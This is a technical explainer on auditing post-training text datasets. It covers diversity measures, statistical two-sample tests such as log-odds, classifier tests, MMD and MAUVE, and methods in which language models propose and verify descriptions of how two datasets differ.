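### Do models write less varied text than people?

Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared 240 essays by people with 120 by four versions of ChatGPT, all on whether broad or specialised knowledge is better. They measured six dimensions:

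- volume, the number of words
- abundance, the number of different words
- variety, using MATTR with a 50-word window
- evenness, or how equally the essay uses its words
- disparity, which depends on how many words share a meaning
- dispersion, or how far apart repeated words are

The models scored as more diverse than people on all six measures. The first two partly reflect length, since the models wrote 350 to 543 words on average and people about 270. People used about 38 different words in every 50, GPT-3.5 about 41 and o4-mini about 45. A classifier using only the four measures that don't depend on length correctly identified 70 of 72 essays as human or machine. The newer models were less like people than the older models were. The size of the gap may not carry over to other writing, because the study used a single essay question and paid participants a flat fee.

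Measures of repetition between texts tend to show the opposite. On a scale where 100 means no overlap, Schaffelder and Gatt scored human answers at 89 and model answers at 80. Kambhatla and colleagues compared compression ratios, which are higher for more repetitive text. Two sets of human-written prompts had ratios of 2.47 and 2.58, while prompts that models wrote from persona descriptions had ratios of 2.84 (PersonaHub) and 3.20 (Tulu 3). These results are compatible with the essay study, because a model can use a rich vocabulary in every essay and still repeat the same outline and phrases across essays.

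Part of the difference between texts is again due to length. On 100 creative-writing prompts, Llama 3.3 70B's answers had a ratio of 2.77, and people's had 2.51. When Kambhatla and colleagues asked the model to match the length of the human answers, its ratio fell to 2.57, closing about three-quarters of the gap. When they gave the model a persona, the ratio was 2.71 whether the persona was a full description or only a few words, such as a job title.

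### What repetitive data does to a model

Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on answers to the same questions, written by one model, by four models, or by people. They then scored the variety of words within each of the tuned models' new answers and between those answers, from 0 to 100 (higher is more varied). The 70B results here come from training on answers written by models of similar size.

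| Source of training answers | 8B, within | 8B, between | 70B, within | 70B, between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.1 | 55.1 | 78.1 | 58.4 |
| One model | 73.1 | 53.7 | 75.8 | 55.1 |
| Four models | 75.5 | 53.0 | 77.4 | 58.9 |
| People | 76.6 | 52.1 | 80.6 | 61.5 |

Training on answers from a single model reduced variety within answers in both cases, by two or three points. Variety between answers also fell for the larger model, but not for the smaller one. The single source was always a Llama model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of using one source from the effect of training a model on its own family's writing.

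Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made a much larger but less controlled comparison using Olmo 3 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. After SFT on 2.3 million examples from two reasoning models, Olmo 3 had lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning. The general-purpose version, trained further from that model on data from more sources, was 38% below the base. The datasets differed in much more than their number of sources. After DPO and reinforcement learning, the two versions had almost equally low diversity.

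Word-level scores would not have shown this narrowing. On story prompts, a length-adjusted version of distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning model, while the distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories were more alike in meaning even though their wording was more varied. To check whether a dataset's answers all make the same points, a reviewer should also measure embedding distances.

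Models can also learn facts less effectively from repetitive data, although the two are only loosely related. Tang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rewritten versions of 200 encyclopedia passages, then asked it questions about the passages without showing them to it. Each rewriting method supplied the same amount of text.

| Method of rewriting | CR | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
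| Active Reading | 4.2 | 90.3% |
| SPA (seven fixed prompts) | 4.4 | 91.3% |
| Rephrasing | 5.1 | 86.9% |
| Questions and answers | 9.0 | 89.6% |
| SEAL (generator trained by reinforcement learning) | 19.2 | 74.2% |

SEAL's data was by far the most repetitive and gave the worst result. Among the other four methods, the question-and-answer data was the most repetitive but did better than rephrasing. The methods also differ in content, and the ratios come from only five passages, so we can't tell from the table how much of SEAL's poor result is due to repetition.

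There is more direct evidence that models learn sentence structure. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the outputs of five larger ones, then tried to identify each small model's teacher from its writing. Using part-of-speech templates, they identified the right teacher between about 50% and 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance. Overall word similarity was almost useless. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) likewise found that models reproduce their teachers' characteristic part-of-speech tag sequences, even after formatting markers are removed. If one model wrote most of a dataset, models trained on that dataset are likely to learn its sentence patterns.

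A model can also learn to use sentence structure as a cue. For *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built training data for OLMo 2 in which each kind of fact had its own sentence template. For example, every fact about a country used the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The 7-billion-parameter model completed 92% of facts correctly in their usual template but only 51% in a template from another subject. When the researchers kept the template and replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 90% of the time.

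A dataset like this one contains many templates, so its overall CR-POS could look acceptable even though each subject has only one template. Reviewers should compute CR-POS for each topic and each source as well as for the whole dataset.

### Variety has no direction

Low lexical diversity can point a reviewer to templates, near-duplicates or a narrow set of generating models, but it doesn't show which views the repeated text favours. A dataset can score high on diversity when all its answers argue for more regulation in different words, and low when they all follow one template that presents both sides of every question equally.

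Suppose every answer in a policy dataset says whether a city should "accept" or "reject" a proposal, and someone swaps the two words throughout. If 62% of the answers favoured the proposals before the swap, 62% oppose them afterwards. TTR, MTLD, distinct-n, Self-BLEU and self-repetition stay the same because they depend only on which words match. CR-POS also stays the same because both words are verbs, and the ordinary compression ratio barely changes.

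## How can a test tell whether two datasets differ at all?

Swapping "accept" and "reject" throughout a dataset barely changes its diversity scores, but counting the two words before and after would reveal the swap. Comparing word counts is the simplest way to look for differences between datasets without deciding in advance what they might be. Other tests compare whole texts, so they can also detect differences in layout, word order or meaning.

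### Words that one dataset uses more

Suppose two policy datasets each contain 1,000 answers of 200 words, and every answer uses either "accept" or "reject" once. "Accept" appears 620 times in the first dataset and 380 times in the second, a ratio of 1.6. "Bylaw" appears six times in the first and once in the second, a ratio of 6, so it would rank far above "accept" in a list sorted by ratio.

A split of six to one is weak evidence of a difference. If a word is equally common in both datasets and occurs seven times in all, at least six of the seven will fall in the first dataset by chance one time in sixteen. Any large dataset has thousands of rare words, so hundreds of them will have extreme ratios by chance. Subtracting one frequency from the other instead favours very common words, because a small random variation in the frequency of "the" can exceed the entire frequency of a rarer word.

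*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) found both faults in US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. With subtracted frequencies, "to" dominated the list of Democratic words and "the" dominated the Republican list. With ratios, the odds of a Republican saying a form of "baby" were 5.4 times a Democrat's, which is informative, but the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4.

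They recommend weighted log-odds with a Dirichlet prior. The prior works like a batch of imaginary text added to each dataset. It contains α₀ words in total, of which α_w are the word w, in proportion to how common w is in some large background collection. If w occurs y₁ times among the n₁ words of the first dataset, and y₂ times among the n₂ words of the second, the weighted log-odds are

δ = log[ (y₁ + α_w) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α_w) ] − log[ (y₂ + α_w) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α_w) ]

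The variance of δ is approximately 1/(y₁ + α_w) + 1/(y₂ + α_w), and dividing δ by the square root of the variance gives a z-score.

In this example, the prior has 100,000 words, and "accept" occurs 10 times in it. The odds of "accept" are 630/299,370 in the first dataset and 390/299,610 in the second. Their ratio is 1.62, so δ is 0.48. The standard error is √(1/630 + 1/390), or 0.064, and z is 7.5. The table gives the same calculation for two other words.

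| Word | First dataset | Second dataset | Ratio of counts | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 620 | 380 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 7.5 |
| bylaw | 6 | 1 | 6.0 | 1.71 | 1.7 |
| the | 10,400 | 10,000 | 1.04 | 0.03 | 2.4 |

"Bylaw" still has the largest δ, but its z-score is unremarkable. The prior affects "the" most, because the background text contains far more occurrences of it than of the other two words. Without the prior, the z-score of "the" would be 3.0. In the Senate speeches, the prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the 20 most Republican words and brought in words such as "infant" and "brutal". Deleting common words would be cruder and, as Monroe and colleagues point out, would also remove "her", which has obvious political content in a debate about abortion.

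The z-score assumes that every word is an independent draw, so answers reworked from a few originals will inflate it. The reviewer also has to correct for multiple comparisons, because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of words. If the datasets cover different subjects, words specific to those subjects will fill the list, which is why Monroe and colleagues compared speeches on one topic at a time.

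They also tried a stricter prior that sets most differences to exactly zero. When they applied it to speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where the parties have little to disagree about, it left only a handful of very slightly partisan words. A reviewer can run the same kind of check on two random halves of one dataset.

Word counts ignore context, so "we cannot accept this" adds to the count for "accept". Counting phrases helps with this example, but no list of phrases covers every way two datasets could differ.

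### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

A two-sample test starts from the assumption that two samples come from the same distribution, and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a version that uses an ordinary classifier:

1. Take equal numbers of texts from the two datasets and label each text with its source.
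2. Shuffle the texts and set some of them aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the texts set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with guessing.

If the datasets do not differ, the classifier can only guess. Its accuracy on n held-out texts then has a mean of ½ and a standard error of √(1/(4n)). With 2,000 held-out texts the standard error is 0.0112, so an accuracy of 0.55 is about 4.5 standard errors above chance. Guessing would produce an accuracy at least that high about four times in a million.

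The same theory gives the number of texts the reviewer must hold out. An 80% chance of detecting a classifier whose true accuracy is 0.55, at a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 620 texts. If the true accuracy is 0.51, it requires about 15,500. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) criticises the method as unsuitable for small datasets, because texts held out for testing can't be used for training the classifier. The test also loses some power because it scores each prediction only as right or wrong and ignores the classifier's confidence.

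The calculation assumes that the held-out texts are independent of one another and of the training texts. Post-training data can easily violate this assumption. If rewordings of one answer fall on both sides of the split, the classifier can memorise which dataset that answer came from and score well above chance, even if the same process produced both datasets. The reviewer should therefore keep all the texts from one template on the same side of the split.

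High accuracy means that individual texts carry clear signs of their source. The best accuracy any classifier could reach is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance, a number from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. An accuracy of 0.55 therefore shows that d is at least 0.1. The true d might be larger, because another classifier might be more accurate.

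A classifier trained to tell two datasets apart can have low accuracy even when they differ in an important way. Suppose 62% of the answers in one dataset favour regulation and 50% in another, and the datasets are otherwise alike. The best possible classifier assigns every answer that favours regulation to the first dataset and every other answer to the second. It is right 62% of the time on the first and 50% on the second, an average of 56%. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, call this a fundamental limitation of such classifiers. When two datasets contain the same kinds of text in different proportions, most individual texts could have come from either.

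### Maximum mean discrepancy

A test can also compare embeddings without training a classifier. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the largest gap between a function's averages on the two distributions, over a family of smooth functions of limited size. The choice of kernel determines which functions belong to the family.

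A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity of two points. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a kernel, the reviewer doesn't have to search through the functions, because the squared MMD reduces to three averages:

MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

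If the average similarity is 0.62 between texts in A, 0.60 between texts in B, and 0.58 between texts from different datasets, then MMD² is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.06.

The reviewer embeds a sample from each dataset and sets the width σ, usually to the median distance between all pairs of embeddings. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) cites evidence that the test performs well with this choice. The reviewer then computes MMD² and compares it with a threshold. One way to get the threshold is to pool the texts, assign them to two groups at random, recompute MMD², and repeat this a thousand times. If three of the thousand random splits give a value as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.004. As with the classifier, related texts have to stay in the same group when they are shuffled.

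*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) explains that with a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and the test will detect any difference given enough data. For text, however, this guarantee applies to the embeddings. If the embedding model puts "the city should accept the plan" and "the city should reject the plan" at almost the same point, the test may need an enormous sample to detect that one has replaced the other.

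A larger MMD means that the two sets of embeddings are further apart, but the number has no natural unit and changes with the kernel and the embedding model, so an MMD² of 0.06 could be large in one setting and trivial in another. A more informative approach is to score each text by its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B, and read the texts with the highest and lowest scores.

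The computation needed for a full MMD test grows with the square of the sample size. Comparing 10,000 texts from each dataset requires about 200 million similarities. Faster approximations exist, but they can miss many real differences. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared conference papers on Bayesian methods with conference papers on deep learning. The full MMD test detected the difference 91% of the time, a fast approximation detected it 26% of the time, and a classifier test using a small neural network detected it every time.

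### MAUVE

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduces a measure designed to compare machine-written text with human text, but it works for any two collections. It embeds all the texts, groups them into 500 clusters with k-means, and calculates the share of each collection that falls in each cluster, giving two lists of 500 shares, P and Q.

The program then compares the lists using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

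KL(P|R) = Σ P(j) log( P(j)/R(j) )

where j runs over the clusters. The divergence is zero if P and R are identical. It is infinite if P has texts in a cluster where R has none, which would often happen if the program compared P directly with Q. The program avoids this by comparing each list with a blend of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. For every λ between 0 and 1, it plots the point

( exp(−c·KL(Q|R)), exp(−c·KL(P|R)) )

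and MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. One coordinate falls when Q contains kinds of text that are rare in P, and the other falls when P contains kinds that are rare in Q. The constant c only rescales the result, and Pillutla and colleagues use 5.

Unlike the other two measures, MAUVE is higher when the datasets are more similar. A value of 1 means the cluster shares are identical, and a value near 0 means they hardly overlap. Using 5,000 texts from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, Pillutla and colleagues measured 0.94 against human web text when the model sampled its words in a way that produces natural prose. When the model always chose the most likely next word, which makes it repeat itself, the value was 0.02.

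MAUVE values are better for ranking than for judging a single comparison. When Pillutla and colleagues replaced the embedding model, the ranking of the text generators hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.993). Changing the number of clusters affected the ranking just as little, but both changes altered the values themselves. Small samples also lower MAUVE, because chance makes the cluster shares uneven. MAUVE has no built-in threshold for significance, so a reviewer should compare a MAUVE value with the one for two random halves of one dataset, using the same sample size and settings.

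Like the classifier, MAUVE is not very sensitive to a tilt. Even if the clusters perfectly separated answers for regulation from answers against it, comparing a dataset with 62% in favour to one with 50% would give a MAUVE of about 0.997.

### Significance and size

None of these tests shows whether a difference is large enough to matter, because a p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the size of the sample. With two million held-out texts, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.502 is barely better than a coin flip, but its accuracy is more than five standard errors above chance. An accuracy of 0.55 on 100 held-out texts is only one standard error above chance. Someone auditing millions of examples can make the sample almost as large as they like.

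Two datasets assembled in different ways are practically never identical, so a test with enough data will nearly always find a difference. The z-score for "the" was 3.0 without the prior. If both datasets were a hundred times larger and the word's frequencies stayed the same, the z-score would be about 30, but the difference would still be one extra "the" in every 500 words.

The reviewer should therefore report the size of the difference with an interval, such as the example classifier's accuracy of 0.55 ± 0.02. Comparing the difference with a familiar one helps in judging its size. If a classifier separates the new training data from the previous version's with 70% accuracy, it is useful to know whether the two versions before that could be separated with 69% or 52% accuracy.

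Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, used classifier accuracy in this way, to measure the size of a difference. They trained classifiers to tell apart answers that one Llama model had produced under different sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Accuracy for pairs of settings ranged from 50% to 59.6%, and they describe even the highest figures as only slightly above chance. If they tested on 1,000 answers per setting, as in their main experiments, 59.6% is also more than eight standard errors above chance. That would be strong evidence that the answers differ, but only the accuracy shows how alike they are.

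### Differences in format

The same classifiers did far better at identifying which of five chat models had written an answer. Their accuracy was 97.1%, where guessing would give 20%. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points, accuracy was still 73.1%. An auditor comparing two datasets written by different models would get overwhelming evidence of a difference even if the answers fully agreed in substance.

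Formatting alone was enough to identify most of the answers, but the classifier also worked without it. When Sun and colleagues deleted punctuation and formatting and kept the words, accuracy fell only to 95.1%. Even with the words in random order, accuracy was 88.9%.

Mansour and Heckel found that formatting had a larger effect in C4 and FineWeb, two collections of web pages for pretraining. A classifier identified which collection a page came from 87% of the time, and 72% of the time after they removed line breaks, list markers and similar features. Two machine learning researchers who tried the task were right 63% of the time. Software that processes the pages causes some of the formatting differences between such collections. In another collection, DCLM-Baseline, the program that extracted the text from web pages inserted extra line breaks between sentences.

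To compare content, a reviewer can repeat the test on plain text cut to equal length, using answers to the same prompts where possible. Format is also worth checking separately, because models learn it. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one base model on Llama's answers and, separately, on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time, so they had learned some features of format or wording from the answers they were trained on.

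### What a null result means

When a test finds no difference, the datasets may be alike, or the classifier or embedding may be unable to represent the difference. Mansour and Heckel compared answers by the chat models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to the same set of prompts. A classifier with 160 million parameters misidentified the source of an answer 48.7% of the time. With 400 test answers from each model, that is less than one standard error better than guessing, so a reviewer might have concluded that the answers were interchangeable. A classifier built on a model with 8 billion parameters was wrong 30% of the time, which is about 11 standard errors better than guessing.

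The choice of embedding model matters most when the differences are subtle. For the five chat models, every embedding model that Sun and colleagues tried gave at least 90% accuracy. For four base models, which have had no post-training, accuracy ranged from 66% with BERT, an embedding model from 2018, to 87% with the strongest. A reviewer who reports a null result should therefore name the representation the test used, as in "this classifier, trained on 20,000 answers, could not tell the datasets apart". The result is more convincing if the reviewer also plants a known difference, for instance by reversing the stance of 10% of the answers in one dataset, and shows that the same test detects it.

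### Why a distance is rarely enough

A reviewer who learns that two datasets are 0.06 apart, or 70% separable, will want to know what the difference is. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, argue that people need to understand a shift, not just detect it, before they can act on it. They offer methods for explaining differences through typical examples, influential examples and readable attributes.

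One study shows why examples are useful. The researchers compared 928 sound recordings of people with 864 from a speech generator, which they found hard to tell apart by ear. They trained a classifier that bases its decisions on short representative clips. The clips showed that people tend to pause before speaking, while the generator starts at once. This difference suggests an obvious way to improve the generator, which a distance between the two sets of recordings would not have revealed.

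Their framework does much less with text, comparing human and machine writing on five attributes, such as whether a text uses formal language or shows a subjective opinion. As with a fixed list of topics, this comparison can't reveal a difference that isn't on the list. One way around this is to have a language model propose the attributes.

Another difficulty is that people disagree on what it means for two collections of text to be similar. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. The researchers often spoke of the "distribution" of a model's outputs, but had no shared definition of it for text. One had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet, and wondered whether the results counted as similar, since they had many different plots but were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

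If she used a distance on embeddings, the result would depend on how much weight the embedding model gives to names and plots. The researchers also cared about several distinct properties, including the typical output, the spread, the points where outputs diverge, and rare outliers that matter for safety. The sample was small and mostly doctoral students, and they discussed model outputs, not training data. But an auditor faces the same choice about which differences to measure. All of these distances could change with a new style of bullet point but would hardly change if thirty answers in a million were dangerous.

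Reif and colleagues also built a tool that merges many outputs into a single graph. In their experiments, people were better at judging which of two sets of outputs was more varied when they used the graph, but better at identifying specific differences between the sets when they read a plain list. For an audit, a good first list is the held-out texts that the classifier most confidently assigned to the correct dataset.

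## How can a language model state the difference between two datasets in words?

The texts that a classifier assigns most confidently show where two datasets differ, but someone still has to read them and say what they have in common. A language model can do this by reading texts from both datasets and proposing predicates, plain-language statements that are true or false of a text, such as "gives a warning". Another model, the verifier, then checks how often each predicate holds in each dataset. The proposals can be little better than guesses, because they are kept or discarded based on these counts.

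### Proposing and verifying

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, developed this method with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Its prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they showed it five texts from each dataset at a time. Two datasets usually overlap, and five random texts might show nothing distinctive. They therefore trained a classifier to predict each text's source and used it to pick telling samples:

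1. Rank the texts in each dataset by the classifier's confidence.
2. Draw ten sets of samples from the most confident 5% of texts, ten from the top 20%, and ten from all the texts.
3. Show GPT-3 each of the 30 sets, have it complete a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", and collect two completions, for 60 predicates in all.
4. Score every predicate on 400 random pairs, each with one text from each dataset.
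5. Report the five predicates with the highest scores.

They cut each completion at the first comma or full stop because GPT-3 tended to add a second claim about the other group, and the verifier would then have had to check two statements at once.

The score estimates classification accuracy, which is how often the predicate identifies the source of two texts, one from each dataset. If h(x₁, x₀) is 1 when people consider x₁ a better fit to the predicate than x₀, and 0 otherwise, then

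classification accuracy = average of h(x₁, x₀) over random pairs

Human judgements on every pair would be expensive, so a question-answering model stands in for people. It judges each pair twice, with the texts swapped the second time, and the pair's score is

½ [ V(x₁, x₀) − V(x₀, x₁) + 1 ]

where V is 1 if the model answers that the text listed first fits better. A pair scores ½ if the two answers cancel out. For a predicate that holds for a share a of one dataset and b of the other, a perfect verifier would give an average of

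½ + (a − b)/2

A predicate that holds for 62% of one dataset and 50% of the other has an accuracy of 56%, which is also the best possible accuracy for the two policy datasets with those shares. On 400 pairs, that gap is about 3.4 standard errors from zero. A gap between 6% and 4% is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, so a true but uncommon difference can easily miss the top five.

GPT-3 did poorly at this task without further training. Zhong and colleagues assembled 302 predicates, had GPT-3 write texts to fit them, and paid people to check whether the texts fit. They then fine-tuned the proposer and the verifier on the results. They tested the system on 54 classification tasks, each with two groups of texts and a human description of one group. They judged whether any of each system's five predicates had the same meaning as the human description or came close, without knowing which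 system had written them.

| Proposer | Verifier | Tasks with a match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters, not fine-tuned | no | 4 (7%) |
| Same | yes | 17 (31%) |
| Same, fine-tuned | yes | 33 (61%) |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned | yes | 41 (76%) |

These scores are outdated, since current models propose and check far better than GPT-3 did. But adding the verifier raised the number of matches from 4 to 17 with the same proposer, which is a good reason to verify newer models' proposals too.

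The human descriptions were sometimes wrong too. One of the 54 datasets was supposed to contrast subjective with objective sentences, and several research groups had used it to test whether models recognise subjectivity. The system described the "subjective" group as quotes from film reviews and the "objective" group as plot summaries. Zhong and colleagues reread the paper that introduced the dataset and confirmed that it consisted of 5,000 review snippets and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries, so a model could do well on it by recognising reviews rather than subjectivity.

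The system also reported that the spam in a collection of text messages contained more hyperlinks. To test whether a classifier would rely on this difference, Zhong and colleagues trained one on the collection and gave it ten of their own research messages that contained links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none once the links were removed. Ten messages is a small test, but it shows how a difference stated in words can lead directly to an experiment, whereas a distance of 0.06 doesn't identify a feature to test.

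### Giving the proposer a goal

The largest difference between two datasets is often not the one the reviewer cares about. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore added a goal to the prompt, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They called the task D5 and judged each predicate on validity and relevance.

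Validity is the difference in how often the predicate holds:

V(h) = (average of T(h, x) over dataset A) − (average of T(h, x) over dataset B)

T(h, x) is how certain people are, from 0 to 1, that predicate h is true of text x. If every judgement is yes or no, validity is a − b, so a validity of 0.12 corresponds to a classification accuracy of 56%.

Relevance is a rating from 0 to 2. Suppose the goal is to learn how high-scoring essays differ in style from low-scoring ones. "Writes in first person" describes style and rates 2. "Uses the word 'I'" is only a clue to style and rates 1, and "argues for abortion" rates 0. "Achieves higher scores" has perfect validity, because that is how the essays were sorted, but is irrelevant to the goal.

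D5 also splits each dataset in half. The system proposes and filters predicates on the exploration half, and people measure validity on the validation half. Without the split, a predicate could score well by describing chance features of the texts used to propose it.

To test whether a goal helps, the researchers built 300 synthetic problems with known answers. In a typical problem, dataset A is entirely in English and dataset B entirely in French, while 60–100% of A is about sports and the same share of B is about art. The goal is to find a difference in topic, so "is in English" is a wrong answer even though it separates the datasets perfectly. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system answered 27% of problems correctly with the goal and 15% without it. Without the verifier, it answered 8% correctly with the goal and 5% without it.

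They also collected 675 problems with no known answer, containing 4.4 million texts in total, from airline reviews to political speeches. For a sample of 100 problems, three of the researchers rated proposals without knowing which ones came from prompts that stated a goal. They considered 79% of the proposals directly relevant when the prompt stated a goal and 52% when it didn't. All of these figures come from GPT-4 and an older GPT-3 model, and a current proposer would do better. Still, stating the goal takes only one sentence, and there is no obvious reason to leave it out.

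Measuring validity with people turned out to be the expensive part. The system produced 3,296 predicates for the open problems, and the researchers could afford to test 21 that looked promising, at a cost of about $1,500. Thirteen passed a Benjamini–Hochberg test with a false discovery rate of 10%. The published details for five of the thirteen show how far a model's estimate can differ from people's:

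| Predicate | Validity by model | Validity by people |
|---|---|---|
| argues for fair treatment of immigrants (Obama's speeches against Trump's) | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| calls illegal immigrants criminals (Trump's against Obama's) | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| has an informal tone (errors of two language classifiers) | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| mentions lack of legroom (a low-cost airline against its parent) | 0.38 | 0.16 |
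| mentions children or family (women's happy moments against men's) | 0.11 | 0.08 |

All five differences are real, but the model's estimates of them are all too high, four by a factor of more than two. The verifier's mistakes probably explain part of this. Selection may explain some of the rest, because Zhong and colleagues picked predicates that scored well on the exploration half, and estimates picked for being high tend to fall on new data. A reviewer should quote the validity measured on held-out texts rather than the one used to select the predicate.

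### An invented example

A developer has 20,000 answers to shopping questions from its usual answer-writing model and 20,000 answers to the same questions from a new model. Before the developer trains on the new answers, a reviewer wants to know whether they serve the user's interests as well as the old ones. The reviewer randomly splits the questions into an exploration half and a validation half, keeping both answers to each question in the same half.

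The proposer receives the goal and 40 exploration answers from each dataset. Its proposals include the three predicates below. A judge model then checks each predicate on 2,000 validation answers from each dataset, with the dataset labels hidden.

| Predicate | Proposer's samples (new, old) | Validation answers (new, old) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses a bulleted list | 29, 15 | 71%, 38% | 33 ± 3 |
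| suggests a purchase the user did not ask about | 4, 1 | 9%, 3% | 6 ± 1.5 |
| warns about a drawback of the product | 5, 12 | 20.7%, 21.3% | −0.6 ± 2.5 |

The third predicate fails. It was sensible to propose it, because 12 of the old answers in the sample contained a warning and only 5 of the new ones did, and fewer warnings would be worrying. But if 21% of the answers in each dataset contain warnings, samples of 40 will differ by seven or more about one time in thirteen, so a proposer that looks for dozens of possible traits will find several such gaps by chance. The difference in suggested purchases was real, although the evidence for it in the sample looked weaker, at four against one.

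The bulleted lists are by far the largest difference, with a validity of 0.33, but they are irrelevant to the goal. The reviewer notes them and moves on to the purchases, where the judge flagged 180 new answers and 60 old ones. A person reads a random 60 of the flagged new answers and agrees with the judge on 51, and reads all 60 of the flagged old answers and agrees on 48. The estimated rates are therefore about 7.7% for the new answers and 2.4% for the old ones, not counting any suggestions the judge missed. The verified statement is that the new model's answers suggest unrequested purchases about three times as often as the old model's.

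The questions in this example were the same for both datasets. If they had differed, a verified predicate might have described only the prompts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives an example from politics. National parks are not a partisan issue, but talk of them predicts an American politician's party because some states have much more public land than others. A reviewer with unmatched datasets should therefore stratify validity by topic, like any other rate.

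### From whole datasets to pairs of answers

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later adapted the method to photographs in a system called VisDiff. One model captions 20 images from each set, GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions, and an image model scores every proposal on all the images. On 50 pairs of image sets with subtle differences, such as people doing yoga in the mountains and people meditating there, the top-ranked description received 61% of the available credit, and the best of the top five received 80%.

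When two models have answered the same prompts, a system can compare the answers pair by pair. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) has GPT-4o read a few pairs at a time and propose axes, such as "formal to friendly". Two judge models then decide which answer in each pair is higher on the axis. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and if the order changes its verdict, the result counts as a tie. VibeCheck drops any axis on which the judges barely agree (a Cohen's kappa below 0.2) or which hardly separates the models. It then gives GPT-4o the pairs whose answers it cannot tell apart using the remaining axes and requests new ones, so later rounds can find differences that more obvious ones had hidden.

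On votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, ten discovered axes were enough to tell Llama 3's answers from those of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus 80% of the time. Accuracy was 72% with ten ready-made axes and 69% with the discovered axes before the extra rounds. Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had read answers by ChatGPT and by humans. VibeCheck found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT sometimes invented facts. A proposer that reads the text without checking its facts is likely to overlook invented ones, because they look like any others.

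Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, applied pairwise comparison to training data itself. Their tool measures which traits distinguish the chosen answers in preference data from the rejected ones, using either a fixed list of traits or traits that a model proposes. Each trait gets a strength:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows the trait more than the other, and κ measures how often the chosen answer is that one, corrected for chance. Chance agreement is ½ because the judge sees the answers in random order. The strength therefore equals the share of all pairs in which the chosen answer shows the trait more, minus the share in which the rejected answer does.

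In general Chatbot Arena data, the strongest traits were structured formatting (0.17) and wordiness (0.16). Greater confidence had a strength of 0.10 and admitting limits or uncertainty had −0.05, so people slightly favoured answers that sounded sure. An auditor worried about hedging would look for this pattern. Findeis and colleagues point out that these are correlations. Formatting, length and confidence may occur in the same answers, and the voters may have cared about only one of them.

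Strength, validity and VibeCheck's separability score are all the share of cases in one direction minus the share in the other. A single number of this kind can't distinguish a rare but reliable difference from a common but weak one. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, report two numbers instead. Frequency is the share of pairs in which either answer shows the behaviour more, and accuracy is how often it is the predicted one. They are related to the combined score by

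combined score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour scores 0.1 if it appears in 10% of pairs, always from the predicted model, or if it appears in every pair and comes from the predicted model 55% of the time. The rare, reliable behaviour is usually more important for a safety audit.

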